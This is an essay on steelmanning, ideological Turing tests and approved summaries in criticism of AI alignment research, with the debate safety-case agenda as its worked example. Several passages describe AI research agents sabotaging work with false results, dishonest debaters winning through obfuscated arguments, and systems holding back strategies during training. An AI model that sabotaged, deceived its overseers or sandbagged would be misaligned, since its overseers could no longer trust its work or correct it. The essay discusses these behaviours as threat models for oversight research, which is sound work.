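# Steelmanning, ideological Turing tests and approved summaries in the criticism of AI alignment research

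## What goes wrong when a critic attacks a position nobody holds?

AI alignment research is the study of how to build AI systems that pursue the goals their developers and users intend. Much of it is organised into agendas, which are research programmes with a stated goal, a method, and a reason to think the method serves the goal. An agenda's proponents are the people who work on it or defend it in public. Nobody has yet shown that any agenda will work for systems far more capable than people, so much of the field's writing is criticism, in which a researcher or an outsider argues that someone else's approach will fail.

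Critics of AI alignment research often refute a claim that its proponents never made, or answer only their least able defender, and the proponents reply that the criticism does not describe their view. Researchers have borrowed or invented several practices to prevent this. A critic can argue against a steelman, the strongest version of the view the critic can build. A critic can also try to state the view so well that its holders accept the statement as one of their own (an ideological Turing test), or ask the proponents to approve a written summary before the criticism begins. Two opponents can search together for the claim on which both their positions depend (the double crux method), or run a joint study (an adversarial collaboration). These practices take time, and whether they are worth it depends first on how much damage misdirected criticism does.

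### Why agendas are easy to misstate

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, a method in which two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, a weaker judge decides who is right, and the developers reward the systems accordingly. The idea is easy to state, but the research agenda is spread across several documents. *UK AISI Alignment Team* (Hilton, 2025) collects a sequence of posts on debate from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025), a talk on the same programme, focuses on how to split a broad safety claim into problems that people can work on in parallel. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest argument that the method serves the goal. That argument is built around a debate protocol that was still forthcoming in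 May 2025, so a critic who read the paper that month could not yet read the protocol.

Research agendas also change. In the original recursive form of debate, the debaters break a question into smaller ones and argue down a single branch. Beth Barnes tested this with human debaters on physics problems and found that a dishonest debater could win with an obfuscated argument, which is a long, plausible argument whose flaw neither side can locate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) introduced a protocol with different roles to deal with such arguments, so a critic who now brings them against recursive debate is attacking a version that its proponents have replaced. The critic may still be right about the problem. Buhl and colleagues, including Irving, were optimistic in 2025 that the new protocol would avoid it, but Irving told 80,000 Hours in a 2026 interview that there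 was no good solution yet. By then Irving had co-founded Resolution, a research organisation that pursues debate as one of several approaches. Its founders write that debate is useless if practical training cannot reach the safe outcomes that the theory describes.

Proponents also disagree with one another. Irving recalled in the interview that he and Amodei, who co-wrote the 2018 proposal, were already arguing in 2018 or 2019 about whether good behaviour learned by weak models would carry over to strong ones. Even the word "debate" has different meanings. Buhl and colleagues mean a recursive game that developers train two models to play. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had existing models debate without recursion or training, before a judge that reads the whole exchange. An objection that defeats one version may not apply to the other.

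### Straw men, weak men and hollow men

A straw man is a distorted version of a view, attacked in place of the view itself. The philosophers Scott Aikin and John Casey give an example in *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014). One speaker reports that many people want the American Philosophical Association to amend its expensive interview system, and another replies that completely abandoning the system, which nobody had proposed, would be a bad idea.

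A critic can also attack a straw man without distorting what anyone said. *Two Forms of the Straw Man* (Talisse and Aikin, 2006) drew attention to a form now usually called the weak man, in which the critic picks a real but weak argument or defender of a view and treats it as the best the view has. In Aikin and Casey's example, a defender of local food offers several independent reasons for it. The critic refutes, perhaps soundly, only the one about fuel savings, then declares the whole movement ludicrous. A hollow man goes further than a straw man or a weak man, since the critic invents a silly position and attributes it to an opponent too vaguely identified to object, often with the words "some say".

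Straw men, weak men and hollow men distort a reader's judgement of an agenda in different ways. A straw man gives the reader a false belief about what the agenda says, and a reader who later meets the real version may think its supporters have retreated to it. A weak man gives the reader true beliefs about an unrepresentative part of the agenda. Readers assume that a critic has chosen an important argument to answer, so a critic who reported only the experiments in which debate failed to help could mislead them without writing anything false. A hollow man ("some safety people think two chatbots shouting at each other will save us") identifies no text or person the reader could check, and the reader ends up judging the whole field by it.

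In *Straw man*, Aikin and Casey (2017) say that straw men misrepresent the overall state of a dispute and have lasting effects on communities that believe them. They think a straw man can be reasonable when a critic uses it to refute a bad argument that many people believe, as long as the critic does not present that argument as the best available. In their 2014 account, the fault is using the weak version to close the argument early and to suggest that the opponent is not competent enough to deserve a hearing.

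The evidence on how often readers are persuaded by such attacks is mixed. Younis (2026), in *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success*, reviews a 2009 experiment by Bizer and colleagues in which participants chose between two fictitious candidates. A straw man helped the candidate who used it when participants thought the election was in a distant state, but made no difference when they thought it was in their own. People who like to form opinions quickly were also easier to persuade with a straw man. Younis then ran three preregistered experiments with written exchanges about charitable giving, in which speakers who misrepresented their opponent seemed less trustworthy and less reasonable to participants.

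That is encouraging, but the participants had both speakers' words in front of them. Someone who reads a critique of an alignment agenda usually sees only the critic's words, and as Aikin and Casey point out, readers can detect a misrepresentation only if they know the correct representation. The penalty that Younis measured is probably smaller when the original position is spread over a dozen posts.

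### Charity, Rapoport and Dennett

Philosophers have long taught the principle of charity, which is to choose the reading that makes a speaker most reasonable when the words allow several. This guards against the straw man, but the speaker may not have meant the charitable reading. Younis quotes Trudy Govier's stricter advice to "interpret as well as you can", with attention to qualifications, irony and context.

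In 1960, the game theorist Anatol Rapoport turned the attitude into a procedure. The critic restates the other side's view until its holder is satisfied, says where the view is valid, and only then criticises it. The important change is that the holder, rather than the critic, judges the restatement. Daniel Dennett's 2013 version, written from memory of his correspondence with Rapoport, has four steps. The critic first restates the position so clearly, vividly and fairly that its holder would be glad to have put it that way. The critic then lists the points of agreement, especially any that are not widely shared, mentions what they have learned from the other side, and only after that criticises the position.

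Younis observes that Dennett asks critics only to restate a position fairly and clearly, not to strengthen it, though people often describe this as steelmanning. Both Rapoport and Dennett also expected an opponent who feels understood to listen better.

Approved summaries suit a conversation between two people, but a research agenda has several authors who have changed their minds at different times, and it is not obvious which of them has to approve the summary.

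### One agenda written four ways

The differences are easier to see on a real case, and for that the argument of Buhl and colleagues needs telling in some detail. They imagine an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Developers send a question to a data centre with no outside connection, the agent works for perhaps twelve hours, it returns something like a research paper, and the developers reset everything. The danger is sabotage, for example a paper with false results. To argue that the agent is safe, a developer would have to defend four claims:

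1. Training has brought the two debaters close to a global equilibrium, a state in which neither could gain by playing differently.
2. At such an equilibrium the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a somewhat larger bound, ε.
4. At an error rate of ε the system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome, because sabotage would take more bad actions than it can get through before the next reset.

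The last claim limits the argument to what they call low-stakes settings. If ρ is the most harm any single decision can do, and k is the delay before the developers retrain the system, then ρk must be small compared with everything at stake.

The theory depends mostly on the second claim. Buhl and colleagues expect that debaters would reach true answers if they set out every argument and counterargument and a judge ruled on each branch, but this process is too large to run in practice. Debate shortens it because good players foresee how the branches would go and argue only one of them. Similarly, a single game of Go between strong players is evidence of who is better, although it follows only one of millions of possible paths. In the newer protocol, a prover breaks the answer into subclaims, an estimator assigns each a probability, and the prover uses those probabilities to choose which subclaim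 to argue further.

A straw man of all this might run as follows.

> Debate researchers think that if two superhuman AIs argue in front of a person, the truth will win. But people lose arguments to skilled liars every day, and a judge who cannot follow the subject will side with the smoother talker, so the plan makes our safety depend on which AI is better at rhetoric.

The remark about skilled liars is fair, but the first sentence misrepresents a conditional argument as a faith in truth. Buhl and colleagues expect reliable human judgement to be among the hardest parts of the case, and they suggest letting debaters block claims on which people are likely to be systematically wrong. The straw man comes close to this real weakness but doesn't address it. A critic could help them by naming an error that would survive the safeguard.

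A faithful report gives the goal, the method, the reason and the conditions, in the critic's own words:

The aim is to reward an AI system correctly when its work is too hard for people to judge. Developers train two copies of the system against each other. One divides its answer into subclaims, the other estimates how likely each is to be true, and they argue until they reach a question small enough for a human, or a model imitating one, to settle. If honesty is the best strategy for both copies and training brings them close to it, the system should be wrong in only a small share of cases. That would be enough only where a few errors do little harm. The argument also requires that the system does not hold back good strategies during training, that neither copy can win with an argument whose flaw nobody can find, and that the judges make no large systematic errors. Its proponents do not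 consider it strong with current techniques.

A critic writing now would also cite experiments, which have had mixed results. Elasky and colleagues had a weaker model judge a stronger model's answers to programming problems and abstract puzzles. In one condition only the stronger model spoke, defending its answer; in the other a critic could also agree or object. The critic raised the judge's score, an average of how well it identified right and wrong answers, by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairings of models, and made no difference in the other two. It helped where the critic was better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just noting them. Further rounds of rebuttal brought no measurable improvement. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports tests on ten scientific and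 technological discoveries. Debate made human judges more accurate, while results for weaker AI judges ranged from significant gains to declines. Elasky and colleagues say that they tested a prerequisite for the safety argument, not the argument itself, and did so in domains where a program can check the answer.

The steelman reads better than either:

> Debate only has to make the first automated researchers right often enough, in a sealed setting, that people can use them to solve the harder cases. It does not have to make a superintelligence honest about everything. A judge can check a computation of a million steps by reading only about 23 bits of the transcript. Weak judges already reject more wrong answers when they hear from a capable critic, and critics improve as models grow. When the protocol cannot settle a question, it gives no answer, so its failures make it less useful but not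 less safe.

The figure of 23 bits follows from a theorem in *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026). One debater writes down the value at every gate of a logical circuit, and the other either accepts the record or points to one gate where it is wrong. The judge reads the pointer, which takes log₂ s bits for a circuit of s gates, and then three more bits for that gate's claimed output and its two inputs. For s = 2²⁰, about a million gates, the total is 20 + 3 = 23 bits. But the theorem assumes all-powerful debaters, who always find the error if there is one. Obfuscated arguments arise because real debaters don't always find it.

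The sentence about critics has a similar gap. Earlier research that Elasky and colleagues cite found that larger models are better critics but also produce work that is harder to criticise. The promise of no answer covers only one kind of failure, where small changes in the probabilities would flip the result. So the critic has combined pieces from separate papers into a case that looks stronger, and has committed the proponents to steps they have not taken. People disagree about whether a critic should do this at all.

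A summary that the authors could approve is plainer:

In May 2025 Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving proposed using debate to limit how often an AI research agent gives incorrect answers, in settings that tolerate some errors. They use "honest" to mean correct. They set out what a developer would have to show, but do not claim that anyone can show it now. The main things missing are evidence that the system has explored its best strategies in training, a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments, and reliable human judgement. They think progress on these is possible, and worthwhile even if AI systems come to do most alignment research.

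The summary is only a candidate until the four authors accept its wording. It has less detail on mechanism than the faithful report and more on scope, meaning what they claim and disclaim, how they use a word, and when. Authors tend to object to how a summary handles these points.

The 80,000 Hours interview contains a small example. The host, Tom Reed, restated the weakness of debate as the chance that a model might be better at arguing for one side than the other, and asked whether that was right. Irving replied that the problem had emerged in experiments with people, and that neither the honest debater nor the lying one had known where the flaw was. A critic working from Reed's version might have proposed balancing the debaters' skill, which would not help when neither can find the flaw. A critic could also attack a view Irving no longer holds, since he might want a less hopeful line about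 obfuscated arguments in 2026 than the one he put his name to in 2025.

### Measuring the benefits and the costs

The most direct benefit of any of these practices would be a more accurate statement of the agenda being criticized, as judged by its proponents. This accuracy can be measured. For instance, in *The ideological turing test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) had people rate arguments for their own position that their opponents had written.

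A critic who describes a position accurately may still not know where the disagreement lies, so locating it is a further benefit. Two people who argue about debate, for example, might discover that they agree about human judges and differ only on whether training can reach the equilibrium. Either side may also change its beliefs, such as the probability it gives to the agenda's success. Convergence means that the two sides' views move closer together. It is distinct from understanding, since people can understand each other very well and still disagree as much as before.

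The most important benefit for safety is change in the research itself. Barnes's finding is a useful comparison because it changed the agenda's direction without needing a steelman or an approved summary. She was working on an experiment within the agenda. She published the obfuscated arguments problem in December 2020, and the protocol meant to answer it appeared in June 2025.

But getting a summary approved takes time from both critics and proponents. The proponents' time may be scarcer. Irving is an author of the 2018 proposal, the 2025 safety case and the 2026 theorem, so every summary of debate that needs approval would plausibly go to him. Approval can also cause long delays, because a criticism can wait months for a reply that takes an hour to write. A few months matter more if there is little time left. Resolution's founders believe that superintelligence may arrive within the next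 few years, and if so, a slow exchange could end after the decisions it was supposed to inform have been made.

The last drawback of these practices is that some criticism never appears, because the critic could not get approval or saw how much work was required and gave up. This drawback is the hardest to count. Only finished exchanges are available for study, so any tally drawn from them will understate the practices' drawbacks.

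## Should a critic improve the other side's argument or only report it?

A critic can combine the 23-bit theorem with the experiments with weak judges to make a case for debate that looks stronger than the one in either paper. The critic could then answer that case or the more guarded one that Buhl and colleagues published. People in and around alignment research have disagreed for years about which approach is better, mostly on LessWrong, a discussion site whose members call themselves rationalists and have included many of the field's early researchers. Early writers there praised critics who repaired an opponent's argument before attacking it, but some of the community's most prominent members later told critics to stop doing this.

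### How the advice changed

Steven Kaas, who blogged as Black Belt Bayesian, described the practice in 2008, before it was called steelmanning. He wrote that people who want to be on the right side of a dispute will refute their opponents' arguments, while people who want to produce truth will fix the opposing argument first and must then fight "the most horrible thing that can be constructed from its corpse".

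The essayist Paul Graham ranked ways of disagreeing from name-calling (DH0) up to refuting an opponent's central point (DH6). Luke Muehlhauser's *Better Disagreement* (2011) added a higher level, DH7, in which the critic improves the opponent's argument and then refutes the central point of the improved version. His example was Wielenberg, an atheist who in 2009 tried to repair Richard Dawkins's main argument against the existence of God and showed that the repaired argument failed too. A footnote mentioned "steel man" as a term for the improved argument. The earliest use recorded in Word Spy's *steel man* is a 2003 joke about a straw man so big that he would soon morph into a steel man.

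*6 Tips for Productive Arguments*, a LessWrong post from about the same time, told readers to "play for all sides" in case they were the smartest person in the argument, and even to invent arguments for positions that nobody in the conversation held. In December 2012 the blogger Chana Messinger defined steelmanning as "the art of addressing the best form of the other person's argument", even if the other person had not presented that form. Later writers adopted this definition.

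Muehlhauser's readers questioned from the start whether critics should announce an improved argument. One advised people to practise DH7 silently, because accepting the result as a steelman would require opponents to admit that someone else had argued their position better than they could. Another thought critics gain little by announcing an improved argument they can refute, since "a dead steel man is as dead as a dead straw man". If they cannot refute it, however, they have to say so, because it may oblige them to change their minds. A third reader warned that if the critic stays silent, the opponent may later make the same repair alone and conclude that the critic never answered it.

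By 2014 a longer warning had appeared on the site, *Dangers of steelmanning / principle of charity*. It gives the example of an ancient Roman who travels to the present and reads a progressive's article in favour of higher unemployment benefits. The Roman finds it absurd to pay people who do not work. Then he remembers to steelman, and decides that benefits would display the power of America and please Annona, the goddess Romans thanked for the grain dole. He now has a higher opinion of the proposal but still doesn't understand the progressive any better. The post warns that people who do this regularly never leave their own worldview and come to think it is more popular than it is.

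The same author added a subtler worry in the comments. The argument about Annona is new and nobody has checked it, but the Roman may trust it because many intelligent people favour higher benefits for other reasons. Readers of a steelmanned alignment agenda could easily make the same mistake by giving the critic's untested argument the credit that the proponents earned for theirs.

In 2016 the blogger Ozy Brennan published a post called *Against Steelmanning*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had founded the institute that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), commented that steelmanning "is not a tool of understanding and communication". He still thought that someone who had met the idea of artificial general intelligence only in a newspaper should steelman it, by imagining what a smarter advocate would say, before dismissing it. But he thought that doing this to a person in conversation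 usually means treating them as though they were as inept as the newspaper.

A year later, in *Some thoughts on public discourse*, Holden Karnofsky (2017) listed steelmanning with straw-manning and nitpicking as things he tried to avoid. Karnofsky spoke for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research whose decisions critics often wrote about. He found steelmanned versions of his own arguments unsatisfying because they "rarely resemble my actual views".

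### Bensinger's case against steelmanning by default

Rob Bensinger's *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche* (2022) collects these remarks along with several years of his own. He starts from the point that what a person believes is a question of fact. He thinks people who steelman tend to treat it as a game in which every player should get a fair share of points, with more for more credible views. A critic who replaces a mistaken belief with a better one makes the mistake harder to notice and learn from. The critic also can no longer explain what the person does, since people act on the beliefs they have.

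Bensinger also objects to the word "charity". People use it for finding out what someone really thinks, for strengthening what they think, and for being pleasant about it, and a critic can do one without the others. To describe a view correctly, a critic may have to dwell on its less plausible arguments, because its holders believe those. A critic may also read someone accurately and be rude about it. Bensinger adds that accusing a critic of being uncharitable is an easy way to escape an objection. If a critic makes a conclusion look absurd, its defender can reply that the critic must have misread it, without offering a better reading. In 2019 he wondered whether the word's vagueness was useful, since it lets people drop a false view by saying they had meant the sensible version all along, but he decided that the word did more harm than good.

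Instead of charity, he recommends civility, learning about the subject itself, looking for cruxes, and trying to pass the other person's ideological Turing test (ITT). To him, passing means describing their beliefs and reasoning correctly, whether or not the critic can imitate their jargon. He still considers steelmen useful for thinking "outside the box".

In his 2016 comment, Yudkowsky suggests that a critic can present a steelman to the other person as a guess that reveals the critic's own assumptions, or can grant the conclusion for a different reason and ask whether that is good enough to move on. The other person may have to refuse the second offer. Suppose a critic of debate grants that the trained debaters will make few errors, because current models have done well in tests. Buhl and colleagues could not simply accept this, because good test results would give them the low error rate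 without the equilibrium argument that the next step of their safety case needs.

Bensinger's evidence is mostly testimony from people who were tired of having others improve their arguments. It shows that steelmen often fail to capture what their targets believe, at least when the targets have unusual views and many critics. But the testimony doesn't establish how often steelmanning has helped someone reach a better conclusion about the world, which was the focus of Zack M. Davis's reply.

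### Davis's reply

In *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, Zack M. Davis (2024) observes that an ideological Turing test (ITT) measures how well one person can model another person's model of the world, and says he would usually rather model the world itself. He says he could not pass as a believer in Islam or extrasensory perception, and calls this a real gap in his knowledge. But he already has strong reasons to doubt both, and has no time to learn why others disagree.

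He also doesn't want critics to have to pass his ITT before they criticise him, because that would make it harder for them to tell him about his errors. This concern has some merit in alignment research. A complexity theorist who finds a mistake in the proof behind a debate protocol should report it at once, even if they can't explain why the authors are hopeful about human judges.

Davis says that anyone who cares about the answer steelmans. If someone's criticism of his idea has a flaw, he wants to fix the flaw and see whether the repaired version exposes a weakness in his thinking. He would learn nothing from rebutting only the original. He compares this to accepting a colleague's suggested code change with further changes, which programmers do so often that they have no name for it.

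The comparison works well for two people working together. But programmers can see and run both the original and the revision, and can reject a change that breaks something. Readers of a published critique can compare the two versions only if the critic prints the proponents' argument next to the improved one, and even then they can't run a test to find out which is better.

Davis concedes that some people who believe they are steelmanning an argument make it worse. He calls the ideological Turing test a crucial remedy for them, though he regards having to use it as "a sign of sickness" and would reserve it for them and for people who persistently straw-man. But critics who unintentionally make an argument worse don't know they have done so. If they use the test only after noticing the problem, it will come too late, so some check with the proponents has to be more routine than Davis allows.

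In a later comment under his post, Davis asked how advice that seemed obviously good in 2008 could have become bad by 2017. Part of the answer may be that Kaas was advising critics on how to find the truth, whereas Yudkowsky and Karnofsky were complaining that others kept rewriting their views. One reader of Davis's post drew nearly this distinction, writing that steelmanning is "best for positions rather than for people". The same reader thought Davis undervalued learning to see things as very different minds do, and admitted to being unable to state Davis's case well enough to pass his ITT, even after a quick second reading. Another thought that both practices deserved regular attention and that arguing over which was more normal had come to resemble a culture war. Neither Bensinger nor Davis counted how often people use either practice, so the disagreement in their titles over which one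 is niche remains open.

### Can a critic strengthen a view without understanding it?

In 2017 Yudkowsky wrote that steelmanning "usually ends up as weakmanning by comparison". A critic who does not yet understand a view cannot tell which parts are essential, and may remove the best one because it looks odd, leaving a version that seems stronger only to the critic.

Addison (2023), in *In favor of steelmanning*, gives an example in which improving an argument is more useful than thinking like the person who made it. He imagines that he dislikes dogs and that a friend, seeing him sad, tells him to get one. If he tried to think like the friend, he would dwell on how joyful dogs are, which doesn't appeal to him. Instead he picks out a remark that the friend's dog makes the house feel less empty, and realises that he should get a cat.

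He has not strengthened the case for getting a dog. The objection therefore applies to a critic who says "this is the best case for your agenda", but not to one who says "your agenda gave me a better idea". Addison accepts something like this. He tells people who steelman to be clear that the result is their own spin, and admits that he often stops at a steelman because passing an ITT is harder. *The Eightfold Path To Enlightened Disagreement*, which gathers the rationalist community's advice into a procedure, puts the ITT before the steelman and leaves criticism until after both. That order is sensible for a written critique of a research agenda, since the critic needs the original to judge whether the new version is an improvement.

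### Condescension and the iron man

Even a successful steelman can offend the other side. A reader of Muehlhauser's post compared it to giving an enemy's champion a bazooka because his sword looks a little wimpy. The champion's owner would resent the slight to their blacksmiths but would use the bazooka if it worked. Benny Smith, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes people who announce a steelman in a tone that suggests the view is crazy and its holders need help to find a sane reason for it. Skeptic Ink's *Against Steelmanning* (2018) also objects that the practice presumes the other person needs help, and adds that a critic cannot know before the exchange which argument is the weak one.

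Smith suggests that critics speak of the argument they "agree with the most" instead of the strongest one. That is more modest, but it steers them towards arguments close to their own assumptions. Addison's suggestion to treat a steelman as fan fiction is safer, because it makes clear that the critic wrote it. Messinger, whose definition of steelmanning had helped to spread the term a decade earlier, liked this because it undermines the implied claim that "I can state your views better than you can". One reply to Smith went further and called condescension a fatal objection, because steelmanning tempts people to invent an imaginary believer instead of getting to know a real one. That seems too strong, since condescension may make a proponent stop listening but doesn't affect whether the improved argument is sound.

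The more serious danger is to third parties. In *Don't Feed The Trolls*, Aikin and Casey use the term *iron man* for an indefensible argument that somebody else has rebuilt into a more defensible one, often for an audience. They describe a 2012 television interview in which Lesley Stahl asked Eric Cantor, a leading Republican in the US House of Representatives, how he squared his party's refusal to raise taxes with Ronald Reagan's tax increases. Cantor denied that Reagan had ever raised taxes, and his spokesperson interrupted to say that Stahl had her facts wrong, though she was right. A blogger then defended Cantor by pointing out that income tax rates were far lower after several years of Reagan than before. This was a better claim, but Cantor had not made it. By presenting it as his, the blogger straw-manned Stahl, making her look dishonest.

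An alignment agenda can be rescued in the same way. Suppose its proponents have never given a good reason to think their method serves their goal, and an early critic says so. A sympathetic reader then supplies a reason. To later readers, the early critic seems to have misunderstood the agenda, which may keep attracting money and staff because of an argument its own researchers do not use. The early criticism stands until those researchers read the new argument and adopt it. Once they do, the argument is theirs and a fair critic should answer it.

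Aikin and Casey accept some repairs of this kind. In their example, a philosophy student says clumsily that people could hardly choose principles of justice without knowing anything about themselves. The professor restates this as a sharper point about how social relations make us who we are. The student had not meant that, but he learns how to contribute. They think a repair becomes a fallacy when the argument is unlikely to be relevant or successful anyway, when the repair would take time that clearer issues need, when it would encourage more badly made arguments, or when it makes earlier critics appear to have attacked a straw man. In *Straw Men, Iron Men, and Argumentative Virtue* (2016), they present this distinction as a limit on the virtue of open-mindedness.

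### When an accurate report is not enough

A critic who only reports can leave a good idea undefended when its proponents have argued for it badly or have not finished developing it. In the years between Barnes's finding and the prover-estimator protocol, an accurate account of recursive debate would have described a method with a known flaw and no answer to it. If the new protocol turns out to work, a critic who stopped there would have misjudged the idea, even though the account of the agenda was correct at the time.

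Bryan Caplan, the economist who coined the term ideological Turing test, suggests a way to avoid some of this without inventing arguments. He wrote on Econlib in 2015 that people usually commit a straw man by assuming that a view's best adherents are barely better than its ordinary ones. His remedy is to look for the smartest and most thoughtful people who hold the view. He thinks they are seldom its leaders, because leadership is largely a popularity contest. This advice suits a large political movement better than an alignment agenda with six people working on it, where the best argument may be one that nobody has thought of yet.

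A critic who has to build a stronger version of the argument can avoid misleading anyone by first showing that the argument as stated fails, then suggesting an improvement, then answering the improved version. One of Muehlhauser's readers attributed this order to good academic philosophy. A comment on *In favor of steelmanning* describes a harsher variant, in which the critic repairs one fault after another to show that the argument breaks down every time. The commenter calls this not a very nice way to act, but it would be especially informative in criticism of an alignment agenda, because it would show proponents that patching the argument won't rescue it. Another of Muehlhauser's readers says mathematicians do something similar when they answer a flawed proof with a disproof that makes clear why the whole strategy was futile.

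### Which practice suits which task

A critic judging an idea needs the best argument for it, whoever thought of it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Steelmanning" and Interpretive Charity*, a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, similarly recommends steelmanning to students because lawyers have to understand the strongest arguments against their own position. Someone deciding whether debate could ever make AI research agents safe needs the best argument for debate, and should not give up on the method just because one paper leaves a gap. The critic only has to present the improved argument as their own, with a remark such as "this is not why its proponents believe it".

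A funder or safety reviewer judging a research group's plan should work from a faithful report, because the group will act on its own reasons. Suppose two teams work on debate. One expects a guarantee about equilibria, and the other wants a better training signal for current models. The same steelman would fit both, but evidence that training never gets near an equilibrium ought to stop the first team and might hardly matter to the second. A reviewer who has read only the steelman cannot tell which team's plan depends on reaching an equilibrium. If the plan is bad and the steelman is good, the reviewer can recommend that the group change its reasons and its experiments together.

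Persuading the group's members also starts from what they believe. *Steelman as the inverse of the Intellectual Turing Test* recommends the ITT for building empathy and trust, which Rapoport also hoped to gain by restating an opponent's view. Addison, though enthusiastic about steelmanning, advises people to keep to something like the ITT during the conversation and to play with steelmen afterwards, in private or with a friend. A steelman is useful for persuasion after the critic has answered the argument that the researchers actually hold. They will probably try to repair that argument, and a critic who has already tried the obvious repairs can tell them whether those worked.

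## Can a critic's understanding be tested, and does it change the discussion?

Bensinger and Davis both treat passing an ideological Turing test as a skill, but disagree about how often critics need it. Bryan Caplan had proposed an actual test, with judges, a vote and money staked on the result. Researchers have since run versions of it on thousands of members of the public. Their results bear on whether such a test could work for critics of an alignment agenda, and whether critics who can state a view correctly argue about it differently.

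### Caplan's bet

Paul Krugman, a liberal economist and newspaper columnist, told an interviewer that liberals can state conservative arguments because they listen, but that conservatives cannot do the same for liberals. His example of conservatives getting liberals wrong was the theory that liberals want everybody to ride trains because trains make people more susceptible to collectivism. Caplan, a libertarian, wrote on Econlib in 2011 that the remark was self-congratulatory but contained a testable claim.

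Caplan suggested putting himself in a chat room with five liberals who had doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour, then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians, with libertarian readers as judges. Caplan offered to bet that he would fool more voters than Krugman. He argued that nobody could get an economics doctorate from Princeton in his day without learning the basics of Keynesian economics, but that it was easy to get one without learning how conservatives differ from libertarians. He wanted the test to compare people in the same field, since a novelist's failure to explain Keynes would mean little.

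One reader complained that Caplan, in the post that proposed the ideological Turing test, had cut the words "In my experience with these things" from the start of Krugman's remark. If so, the post began by slightly misstating Krugman's view, because the cut made his impression of some conservatives sound like a claim about all of them.

The judges in Caplan's design hold the view themselves, and two stories from his readers suggest why. David Friedman recalled defending Barry Goldwater, the conservative candidate for president, to a friendly stranger at Harvard in 1964. The stranger had not heard his arguments before, could not answer them, and tentatively asked whether he was defending Goldwater as a joke. Friedman did support Goldwater, but his arguments were so good that an outsider suspected him of pretending. In the other story, the judges were insiders. The novelist Ken MacLeod is a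 Trotskyist who votes Labour, yet the Libertarian Futurist Society has given its annual award to two of his novels, which have convincing libertarian characters.

Caplan also wrote that a position is less likely to be correct if people can explain it correctly and still disagree with it. This inference helps to judge who is right only if one side passes the test more often than the other.

### Hawks, doves and a baseline

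Psychologists had run a test similar to Caplan's four decades earlier. On Econlib in 2013, he quoted Clark McCauley's account of a 1972 study by Dawes, Singer and Lemons, who recruited students for and against the Vietnam War. These "hawks" and "doves" wrote statements that they thought the typical hawk and the typical dove on campus would endorse. A second group of hawks then accepted or rejected the hawk statements, and a second group of doves judged the dove statements.

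Hawks rejected 16 of the 40 statements doves wrote in imitation of them as too extreme, but they also rejected 11 of 40 written by other hawks. The 40% rejection rate therefore overstates how often doves misdescribed hawks. Doves rejected 9 of 40 imitations by hawks and 8 of 40 statements by other doves. McCauley concluded that doves exaggerated the extremity of the typical hawk, while hawks showed only a weak tendency to do the same to doves. With 40 statements in each group, the difference of five in the hawks' rejections is weak evidence.

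The study suggested that people may exaggerate their opponents' views because moderate or neutral information about opponents is harder to absorb, or because an extreme position is easier to dismiss. Caplan thought a well-designed test would remove the temptation to exaggerate, since a critic who describes a position accurately is more credible when rejecting it.

One of his readers suggested a third explanation, that the writers and the judges may have had different people in mind. A student might accurately describe the hawks she had met, and the students who called themselves hawks might still reject the description. The same could easily happen with an alignment agenda. A critic who has read mostly forum comments about debate could report them faithfully and still fail a test marked by the researchers who wrote the safety case.

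### Three British controversies

Brand and colleagues turned the idea into a test that researchers can score. They used three subjects on which people in Britain disagree: veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit. For each subject, 100 people from each side gave three reasons for their own position and three that someone on the other side might give, for a total of 3,600 reasons from 600 writers. Another 1,200 people then rated the reasons from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), without knowing which side the writers were on. Ten people from each side rated each reason.

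The researchers edited the reasons before the raters saw them, changing "they might be scared of needles" to "I am scared of needles" and removing insults. One writer had called vaccine opponents idiots who think they will become magnetic, but the raters saw only "I think I will become magnetic or have trackers in me". The test therefore measured whether writers knew the other side's reasons, not whether they could express them without contempt.

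A reason passed the absolute criterion when someone who held the position rated it 6 or 7, meaning "agree" or "strongly agree". To set the relative criterion for each position, the researchers averaged the ratings that its holders gave to one another's reasons and rounded the result to the nearest whole number. An imitation passed if it received at least that rating.

| Writers | Posing as | Average rating of genuine reasons | Average rating of imitations | Absolute pass rate | Relative pass rate |
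|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegans | Non-vegans | 4.49 | 4.46 | 32% | 71% |
| Non-vegans | Vegans | 6.00 | 5.81 | 71% | 71% |
| Vaccine supporters | Vaccine opponents | 5.57 | 5.00 | 49% | 54% |
| Vaccine opponents | Vaccine supporters | 5.96 | 5.21 | 54% | 54% |
| Leavers | Remainers | 5.12 | 4.88 | 46% | 64% |
| Remainers | Leavers | 5.23 | 4.97 | 44% | 66% |

On the absolute criterion, non-vegans seem to understand vegans far better than vegans understand them, but the difference comes from the raters. Vegans readily agreed with almost any reason for being vegan. Their average rating of 6.00 set the relative threshold at 6, the same as the absolute one, so the non-vegans' pass rate was 71% on both. Non-vegans gave lukewarm ratings to everything. Their average for their own side's reasons was 4.49, which rounds down to a threshold of 4, or "neither agree nor disagree". Since they seldom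 gave each other a 6, a vegan posing as a non-vegan was unlikely to get one. The relative criterion corrects for this, but it also lets a vegan pass when the rater neither agrees nor disagrees.

Rounding also makes the relative pass rates hard to compare between subjects, because an imitation needed a 6 to pass on vaccines but only a 5 on Brexit. The average ratings are a better guide. Imitations scored below genuine reasons in all six cases, by about a quarter of a point on Brexit, by less on veganism, and by more than half a point on vaccines. So people understood the other side less well on vaccines, though not by as much as some accounts of polarisation suggest.

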